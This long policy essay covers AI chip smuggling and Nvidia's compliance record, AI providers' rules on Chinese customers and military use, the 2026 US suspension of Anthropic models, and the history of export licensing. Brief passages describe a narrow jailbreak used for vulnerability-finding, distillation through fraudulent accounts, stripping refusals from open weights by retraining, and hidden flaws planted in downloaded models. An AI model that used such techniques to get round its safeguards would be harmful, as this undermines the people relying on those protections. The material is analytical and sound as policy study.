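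AI chips should be easier to track than cheap electronic parts. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, weighs more than 100 kilograms and needs a building with a strong power supply. Nvidia also sells most of its output to a limited number of large customers. If it chose to, it could learn much more about where its chips go than Texas Instruments can about a part that costs fifty cents.

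### What a supplier is supposed to know

Under American export rules, a supplier's liability for what a buyer does with a good often depends on the supplier's "knowledge". This includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer if the supplier consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided the facts. BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", such as a buyer whose business does not fit the order, and tells exporters not to "self-blind". Refusing to look is therefore no legal defence, but it is hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service points out that the knowledge standard limits how far firms are liable for the end use of their exports.

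Suppose a supplier has doubts about a buyer that orders $1 billion of chips, and would make $600 million on the sale. The maximum civil penalty is normally twice the value of the sale, or $2 billion here. A supplier that cares only about money does better to ignore its doubts as long as it thinks the chance of paying that penalty is below 30 percent, since 30 percent of $2 billion is $600 million. If officials usually settle for half the maximum, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

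The calculation changes if other customers are waiting, as they have been for Nvidia for most of the time since 2023. Turning away a suspicious buyer then costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of a penalty is a good reason to check buyers. This is probably the best reason to doubt that Nvidia deliberately ignored diversion. The argument is weaker for its indirect Chinese business as a whole, which may have been too large to replace easily.

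Sometimes a supplier's own staff know who the real buyer is. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution that BIS had listed in 2015. The university ordered under another name, and employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew it was an alias. The Congressional Research Service puts the penalties at about $213 million.

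An order placed with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was better disguised. In October 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found a processor made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing any business with Huawei. Outside analysts estimate that TSMC made between two and three million of these processors, which would make this a much larger diversion than any known case of smuggled Nvidia chips. TSMC had the full design and could see that it was a powerful AI processor, an odd product for a small company. It cut Sophgo off and told the American government, but Huawei already had its stockpile.

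### How many AI chips smugglers have moved

The most careful estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It calculated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The calculation relied heavily on press reports, and the resellers whom journalists interview have a reason to exaggerate their stock.

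A second figure supports this. The Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers got at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after Washington tightened its rules in the spring of 2025. At about $35,000 a chip, that is nearly 30,000 chips, or a little over 100,000 a year at that rate. If the 140,000 chips of 2024 were all as powerful as an H100, they would have about a sixth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's total output in 2026. They were a few percent of Nvidia's production for a year.

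American prosecutors have described the methods in detail.

- In Florida, prosecutors in November 2025 charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with using a Tampa company as a front. It presented itself as a real-estate business. They say that about 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that agents stopped two later shipments.
- In Houston, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
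- In New York, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The case concerns about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of them on to China and set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

If the New York allegations are true, that case could account for tens of thousands of chips, far more than the Florida and Houston cases together. It also undermines the common reassurance that inspectors can check a data centre by counting boxes, because some of the boxes may be dummies.

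Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The case involved about $390 million in transactions. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's authorities did not know at the time whether that was their final destination.

Washington's decision to allow some chip sales to China has complicated its smuggling prosecutions. The Justice Department announced the Houston case on 8 December 2025, the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. In a smuggling case in the same city, a federal judge ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House material on the president's chip deals with China, then reversed himself in June 2026 and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Defence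 lawyers can ask why a smuggled chip would threaten national security if a licensed one does not. The government replies, fairly, that it chooses and screens the licensed buyers, but officials have also approved sales to companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

### Singapore's invoices and Megaspeed

Many people first suspected Singapore because of a figure in Nvidia's accounts. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, 18 percent of its revenue. Shipments there came to less than 2 percent of revenue, so more than $21 billion of goods went elsewhere.

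Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices while the goods almost always go to other countries. In August 2025 it added that more than 99 percent of the data-centre computing revenue it billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. The gap between what Nvidia bills to Singapore and what it ships there is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. But the figures don't rule smuggling out, because they cover only the first delivery, and a diversion of one or two billion dollars would hardly show in totals this large.

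Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese games company, has bought around $2 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, according to press reports, much of it for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American officials have been investigating whether it passed chips on to China, which would be illegal, or rented them to Chinese customers, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Megaspeed has said that it complies with the law.

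Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes Nvidia as saying it did so voluntarily, when Megaspeed was not on any restricted list and BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence for a particular customer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, they let a year of sales go ahead without warning Nvidia, which could have stopped them.

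A supplier that acts only on a formal letter is letting the government judge for it. Nvidia eventually acted without one, which counts in its favour, but only after investigators had asked for its records. It has not explained publicly what it had checked before then.

### Huang's denial and his testimony

In May 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's smuggling stories as tall tales, Jensen Huang said in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody was going to carry one off in a backpack. That was true of Nvidia's newest racks, but smugglers could still move single chips and eight-chip servers, the kind of equipment involved in the American and Singaporean cases.

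On 1 December 2026 Huang told House investigators in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". According to Meeks, by the end of more than 11 hours of questions Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republican majority said that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling to the company.

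Two days later Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Asked whether smuggling was taking place, he answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His written testimony now used the past tense about Megaspeed: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He promised to investigate, and said at the hearing that Nvidia was looking at Megaspeed affiliates it had learned about from recent news reports.

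In his defence, Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them. He also pointed to the length of the supply chain. In the transcript *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), he explains that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies, and that "along the path there are sources of leakages". When Senator Andy Kim asked about the companies that rent chips out, Huang said that it was hard to know the end users because they were not his customers.

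Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about smuggling when it was already front-page news. She cited his claim to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, though some had since reportedly turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai. Senators also raised a conflict of interest, because Huang had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

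Warren's accusation is true only if Huang knew his denials were false. The public evidence doesn't establish that, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. It is easier to support a weaker criticism, that in May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion when he could have said that he hadn't seen any and was still checking. By then, Chinese resellers had been advertising restricted chips to journalists for well over a year. Nvidia earned money from the diverted chips, which gave Huang a financial reason not to look for the evidence.

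Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence that can help show where chips are, although Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. Lawmakers want to make these location checks compulsory.

### The freeze in Southeast Asia

The November 2026 rule also requires export licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east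 Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters story. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

A freeze on four whole countries also hits hospitals, universities and banks that have nothing to do with China, and in that respect it resembles the American satellite rules of 1999. Nvidia had little choice about part of the freeze, because it could not legally ship to many of these buyers without licences that nobody had yet had time to obtain.

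In his defence, Huang told senators a week after the freeze that the users at the end of the chain were not his customers. That is true, and it may explain why Nvidia did not know about them. But Nvidia had just stopped Dell and Super Micro from delivering their own servers to their own customers in four countries. With that much power over its partners, Nvidia could have required them years earlier to identify the final users as a condition of getting scarce chips.

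## How model providers decide which states may use their models

Jensen Huang told senators that the people at the end of Nvidia's supply chain were not his customers. A company that serves a model over the internet can't easily say the same of its users, because every request passes through computers it controls. It can usually see what a customer is doing and cut off the account within minutes. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up both abilities.

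| Product | Can the supplier see how the buyer uses it? | Can the supplier stop the use later? | Can the supplier ration each use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery shell | No | Only by refusing further orders | Yes, since each shell works once |
| AI chip | Very little without tracking software | Hardly, except by withholding repairs and updates | No |
| Model served over a network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
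| Published weights | No | No | No |

In one respect, a served model is more like an artillery shell than a chip, because the customer has to go back to the supplier for every use.

A provider can learn a lot from what users submit to its models, as OpenAI showed in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), somebody linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. From these, OpenAI learned of a large state effort to suppress dissent, which it made public. Du Pont, which had a partnership to protect, kept quiet about German powder in 1924, whereas OpenAI lost nothing by exposing this user.

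A provider cannot take back the answers it has sold, however closely it watches. A competitor can collect millions of these answers and train its own model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original but costs much less to make. Distillation spreads knowledge much as the licences of the 1930s did, but without the provider's consent.

### Location and ownership

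Most providers start with a list of countries. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* warns that the company may block accounts that use its developer interface (API) from a place not on the list. The list omits mainland China but includes Afghanistan, even though the United States has sanctioned the Taliban, who govern it. The list therefore shows where OpenAI does business, but it is a poor guide to which governments the company trusts.

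OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers in July 2024. China had long blocked ChatGPT, but developers there could still use OpenAI's models through the API. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that neither the US nor the Chinese government had forced the decision, and that the block gave Chinese companies such as Baidu and Zhipu a chance to win OpenAI's former customers.

A Chinese company can get around a country-based ban by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic responded by barring any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in regions it does not serve, "regardless of where they operate", RTÉ reported. Anthropic warned that such subsidiaries could build applications that end up serving hostile armies and intelligence services. According to The Decoder, it also gave as reasons that the law in these countries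 can compel companies to hand over data, and that the companies could use its models' outputs to train their own.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's restriction the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. That overlooks OpenAI's decision to do so the year before, but Anthropic seems to have been the first to consider who owned the customer. A 50 percent ownership threshold is simple but fairly easy to evade. A company with 49 percent Chinese ownership passes, even if its founders and engineers are all in Shanghai, and owners can hide a majority stake behind nominees.

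OpenAI and Google did not follow. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied advanced AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, because the list mainly restricts what the Pentagon may buy. The US government had also approved the same three groups to buy H200 chips, so it would have been odd for officials to condemn OpenAI and Google for selling to them.

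InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report, describes how the companies defended themselves. OpenAI said that it allows Chinese-owned customers where it can check that they follow its rules and can detect distillation, and that it does not exclude anyone for nationality alone. In June it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the American government. Google said that its terms forbid distillation, but conceded that geographic restrictions are easy to get around. Anthropic admitted that its ban was hard to enforce, and had begun closing some of the workarounds only the week before.

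| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China | Not served | Not served | Not served |
| Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Allowed where OpenAI can monitor them | Barred above 50 percent ownership | Allowed, for example in Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Training a competing model on the answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Military use | Bans weapons work and requires approval for national-security uses | Bans weapons work, with negotiated exceptions for some government customers | Dropped its pledge not to build weapons in 2025 |
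| Published weights | Some smaller models | None | The smaller Gemma models |

The contracts also assign responsibility for breaches of export law. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbade use for the benefit of any embargoed country or restricted person, and let OpenAI suspend a customer to prevent a security risk. The version in force in August 2026 makes the customer "solely responsible" for ensuring that its use complies with trade laws, according to the terms tracker ConductAtlas. This resembles the chip makers' argument that a seller cannot be responsible for what the end user does. The argument is less persuasive from a company that can monitor how its product is used, and a contract between a provider and its customer does not bind the government.

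### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A provider's rules can also restrict its own government. The US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the military's classified networks. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not accept the phrase without two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

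The department said it did not want to do either, but it objected to a private company setting the limits. Officials argued that laws and military directives already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that commanders could not call a supplier in the middle of an operation to ask whether its terms allowed the next step. If the Pentagon accepted one company's exceptions, it could also expect other companies to ask for their own.

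Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets alone. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life. He supported the use of Claude for foreign intelligence and for weapons that keep a human in control, and said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single mission.

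The two sides were closer on what the military should do than on who should decide it. If the department was right that it would never do these things, the exceptions restricted it little in practice, and if existing law was adequate, Anthropic gained little from them. Each side evidently thought that the law might change or be interpreted loosely.

Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. About an hour before it passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for firms it suspected of serving foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel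 designation under a different law. The two sides were still in court in August.

The government's case rested in part on the argument that a supplier with strong views could disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic answered that it had no way to reach Claude once the model was running on the military's own systems. If that is right, a model on a customer's closed network is more like a chip than an internet service, and the provider's main safeguard is the contract it signs beforehand. That helps explain why both sides fought so hard over two clauses.

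OpenAI reached its own classified agreement with the department within about a day of the deadline. The deal, as described in OpenAI (2026), allowed all lawful uses but said the models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on serving the models from the cloud, where its safeguards and cleared staff would stay in place. Critics replied that the wording mostly restated existing law. After an outcry, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the announcement had looked opportunistic.

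The Pentagon therefore had a replacement in OpenAI almost at once, and Anthropic's refusal kept very little from it. The refusal may still have affected what OpenAI promised, since OpenAI would have been under less pressure to publish any limits if Anthropic had quietly signed. Electric Boat had also refused its own government, by not letting navy yards build its type of submarine, but it did so to protect its patents. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract and much of its federal business for its two exceptions, which makes a purely commercial motive hard to believe.

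### The order of June 2026

Until 2026 the US government controlled AI mainly by restricting chip exports. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, later abandoned, included the first export control on model weights but exempted published ones. The government became interested in controlling models again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.

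On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several departments to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework, within 60 days, under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose some of those partners together. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

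On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive applied the idea of a deemed export, in which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it, to a product with hundreds of millions of users. A provider usually knows where its customers connect from and how they pay, but seldom their citizenship. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

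The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked generally. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier provider could release any model. It still supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

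The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Mythos had alarmed security experts well before June, and a government that believes a safeguard has failed cannot wait for Congress to write a better statute. Commerce later said it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It uses the same term for chips. But officials have published no evidence that would let outsiders check Anthropic's description of the danger.

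Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that export controls normally target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order suspended an entire service for a whole class of people. Because the ban covered all foreigners, it applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency.

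In late June, the US Commerce Department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In AI safety, alignment usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend, and a model aligned with one government's interests could still be unsafe. DW reported that, in return for the lifting of restrictions, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

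The reporting condition goes further than the rules for chip makers. A provider can accept such a duty because it sees how its models are used. Foreign customers may object, since a company that reports malicious activity to the US government also has to decide what that government would consider malicious.

### A voluntary framework in practice

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, came on 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown. It went only to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release, and added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported. Altman called the limited launch bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

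Critics on the right and the left concluded that the government was now licensing models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology group on the right, called the arrangement an involuntary approval regime in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Center accepted that restricting Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objected that outsiders could not check whether the restriction was justified. An administration with an unpublished standard could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's.

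The earlier quarrel makes this worry more serious. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the suspicion that officials were not very frightened by Fable and wanted to punish Anthropic for its stand on military use. The order of events fits that suspicion, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic attracted attention because its models were the best at hacking. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon, yet its own launch was restricted two weeks later, which is some evidence against pure retaliation.

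The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. British government testers had examined Fable before its release. If the framework now forbids that, it would remove one of the few independent safety checks on frontier models, even though it was meant to improve security.

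### Deals for national AI programmes

When OpenAI and its rivals sell to a national programme, they offer the state access to models, help with data centres and sometimes versions adapted to its language. The buyer gets good technology quickly, but accepts the risk that the company or its government will cut it off. For friendly countries, that risk was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when an American order shut off allied users with a few hours' notice. The shutdown will have worried governments that were planning to build public services on American models.

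Running the model inside the customer's own country protects the customer from a network cut-off, but it puts the weights, the provider's most valuable asset, where the host state could seize or secretly copy them. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to join the planned Abu Dhabi campus. American security depends more on whether the weights of its best models will be stored there, and who will guard them, than on how many Emiratis use ChatGPT.

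The US government supports such deals through its programme for exporting American AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The government gets nothing in return for approving those deals. It could ask for security for the model weights or limits on Chinese tenants, and the best time to ask is before the provider signs.

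Anthropic's treatment of foreign states has been less uniform than its China rule suggests. In a staff memo that leaked in July 2025, Amodei said that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, though this would probably enrich dictators, because it was difficult to run a business on a rule against ever benefiting bad people. That September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, the same week that Anthropic announced its ban on Chinese-owned customers. The distinction is defensible, since an investor does not get to run the model and Qatar is no military rival of the United States. But it shows that the policy targeted rivals of the United States, not authoritarian governments in general.

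### Open weights as supply to all sides

Any state that distrusts American providers can download a model instead. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models and was free to download, according to Fortune (2026). A provider that releases open weights does not choose its customers. It supplies its own country, rival states and everyone else at once, and cannot stop supplying them later.

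Licence terms do little to control which states use a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised, but its licence had not prevented it. A few days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. The case shows that Meta could not enforce its terms, but it does not show that much harm followed, because ChatBIT was apparently a modest tool based on an old model.

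Chinese open-weight models have also spread widely in the West. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot and Alibaba are dual-market suppliers much like Nvidia, but their home market is China.

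For a Western buyer, the open version is in some ways safer. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers sends nothing to Beijing, and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. A buyer using a Chinese model on Alibaba's cloud would face both risks. A downloaded model may still contain biases or hidden flaws that its developer put there, and these are hard to find. Open weights appeal to cautious customers because the supplier has no further control over them, but that lack of control also alarms people who worry about misuse.

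After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials discussed banning Chinese models, partly because they feared a crippling cyberattack. Several heads of American AI companies objected, although a ban would have removed some of their competitors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and Huang joined the argument a day later. Nvidia has an interest in free models because they create demand for chips to run them. OpenAI's motive is less obvious. It may have believed what Brockman said, or it may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would use the same power on American ones, as it had done in June.

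Such a ban would also face legal obstacles. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls have to target certain chokepoints. The most likely chokepoint is chips, because a free model still needs computing power to run.

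### What Moonshot took out and Alibaba kept back

A developer that wants to prevent certain uses of a model has to do so before it publishes the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

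Filtering out the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, about a sixth. Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, and a developer cannot remove that without ruining the product.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is still a better safeguard than the usual one, which is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anybody who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little extra training, but they would have to teach the model any knowledge it lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that a model trained on data filtered of biological-weapons material still lacked that knowledge after a good deal of deliberate retraining. The model could still use the information if a user supplied it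 in the request. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology is a narrower subject.

Moonshot's motives were probably mixed. American officials had talked of a ban in July on cybersecurity grounds, so Moonshot had a good commercial reason to release a less dangerous model if it wanted to keep its Western users. But it also gave up some performance that its competitors might advertise. If the version that scored 90.5 percent was a complete unfiltered model, Moonshot presumably still has it, and the Chinese government could ask for it. The filter would then protect foreigners from other users of Kimi but not from the Chinese state.

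Alibaba made the opposite choice with Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November and claimed could rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that the company did not publish the weights. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing weaker ones. The obvious reason is money, since customers who want the best Qwen model have to rent it from Alibaba's cloud. Keeping the weights private also lets Alibaba watch for misuse and cut off abusers, which is safer, at least for people who trust Alibaba and the government it answers to.

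### What refusing a rival achieves

A provider's refusal prevents harm only to the extent that the rival can't get something nearly as good elsewhere. Suppose that full access to the best American model would do 100 units of harm to American security, and that the best free open-weight model already enables 80 of them. If every American provider refuses, they prevent 20. If Anthropic refuses while OpenAI and Google keep selling to the same Singapore subsidiaries, its refusal prevents almost nothing, and the replacement share is close to 1. When a developer such as Moonshot releases a better open-weight model, the 80 rises, and a refusal by Anthropic can prevent less harm.

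Anthropic knew that its competitors might take the business. An executive put the cost of the ownership rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The company's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the cost was noticeable but bearable, at perhaps 4 to 6 percent of revenue.

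The ban also had a commercial benefit, since a company that can keep out customers who would distill its model protects its product from low-cost imitation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic also argued that distilled models lose the original's safeguards, which is a real safety concern. The number of accounts and exchanges shows how porous the ban was, since Anthropic did not serve China at all.

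Safety is one argument for OpenAI's policy of serving Chinese-owned companies where it can monitor them. A customer using OpenAI's service leaves a record, and OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, whereas a customer running Kimi on its own machines leaves no such record. But OpenAI caught the Alibaba-linked users only after they had begun, and they could keep whatever they had already collected. Monitoring works better against a user who asks for something dangerous than against one who asks millions of harmless questions to copy the model.

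None of these rules makes a Chinese laboratory more careful with its own models. Refusing it access can slow it down, and distillation can speed it up, but no American provider's terms require a foreign customer to test its own systems before release. The ownership rule therefore serves American security more directly than safe AI development, and it also protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic's two exceptions for the Pentagon are better evidence that it will give up business for a safety limit, because it lost a customer it wanted to keep over them.

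## How export licensing changes what suppliers do

Export licensing applies to every supplier in a country, including those that would rather sell, whereas Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers covers only its own sales, and the company can drop it at any time. Since 1935 governments have added several other rules to licensing, each targeting a different part of what a supplier could gain from a foreign order.

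| Rule | Whom it bound | How governments enforced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality Act, 1935 | American arms makers, exporters and importers | Registration, a licence for each shipment, fines and prison |
| CoCom, 1950–94 | Western governments, eventually seventeen, which licensed their own firms | Each member's own law, with pressure from Washington |
| Arms Export Control Act, 1976 | American arms exporters, and foreign buyers who wanted to resell | State Department licences, fines, bans on exporting, notice to Congress |
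| Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, 1977 | American companies and foreign ones listed in the United States | Prosecutors and the stock-market regulator |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Member governments, loosely | Exchange of information |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Governments that ratified it | Annual reports and, in some countries, the courts |

### The munitions board of 1935

The Neutrality Act of August 1935 required American arms companies to register with the State Department and get a licence for each shipment abroad. A National Munitions Control Board of five cabinet secretaries oversaw the system. Offenders faced up to five years in prison and a fine of $10,000.

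The act mainly made the companies' sales less secret. The Nye Committee had needed subpoenas to learn what American firms were selling abroad, but under the act the board regularly published the value of arms licensed for each country. The act had much less effect on whether companies sold arms, because officials had to grant a licence unless the shipment would break the act, another law or a treaty.

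The case of Robert Cuse, a New Jersey dealer in aircraft engines, showed how little US licensing officials could do to stop a sale. In December 1936 he applied to send about $2.8 million of aircraft and parts to the Spanish government, which was fighting a civil war. The State Department had asked exporters to stay out of Spain voluntarily, but the Neutrality Act covered only wars between states. The department had no legal ground for refusing Cuse, so it granted the licences. President Roosevelt called the deal legal but unpatriotic. Congress rushed through a special embargo in the first days of January 1937, just after a ship had left New York with part of the cargo.

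An informal request worked better on larger companies. In July 1938 the department asked aircraft makers not to sell to countries that bombed civilians, meaning Japan, and nearly all of them complied. Most hoped for orders from the US Army and Navy, which probably mattered less to a dealer like Cuse.

### CoCom and sales lost to allies

American licences could not stop a European firm from taking an order that an American firm had to refuse. To deal with this problem, the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Paris committee whose rules Toshiba Machine later broke. Its members agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc, and any member could block an exception. CoCom worked by lowering the replacement share. A British machine-tool maker gave up a Soviet order more readily if its German and Japanese competitors had to give it up too.

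CoCom had no treaty behind it and no inspectors. Each government was left to prosecute its own firms, and Japan did not prosecute Toshiba Machine for more than a year after someone reported the company. In 1951 the United States had threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, but that threat weakened as Europe recovered. In the 1970s the United States itself asked for more exceptions than any other member.

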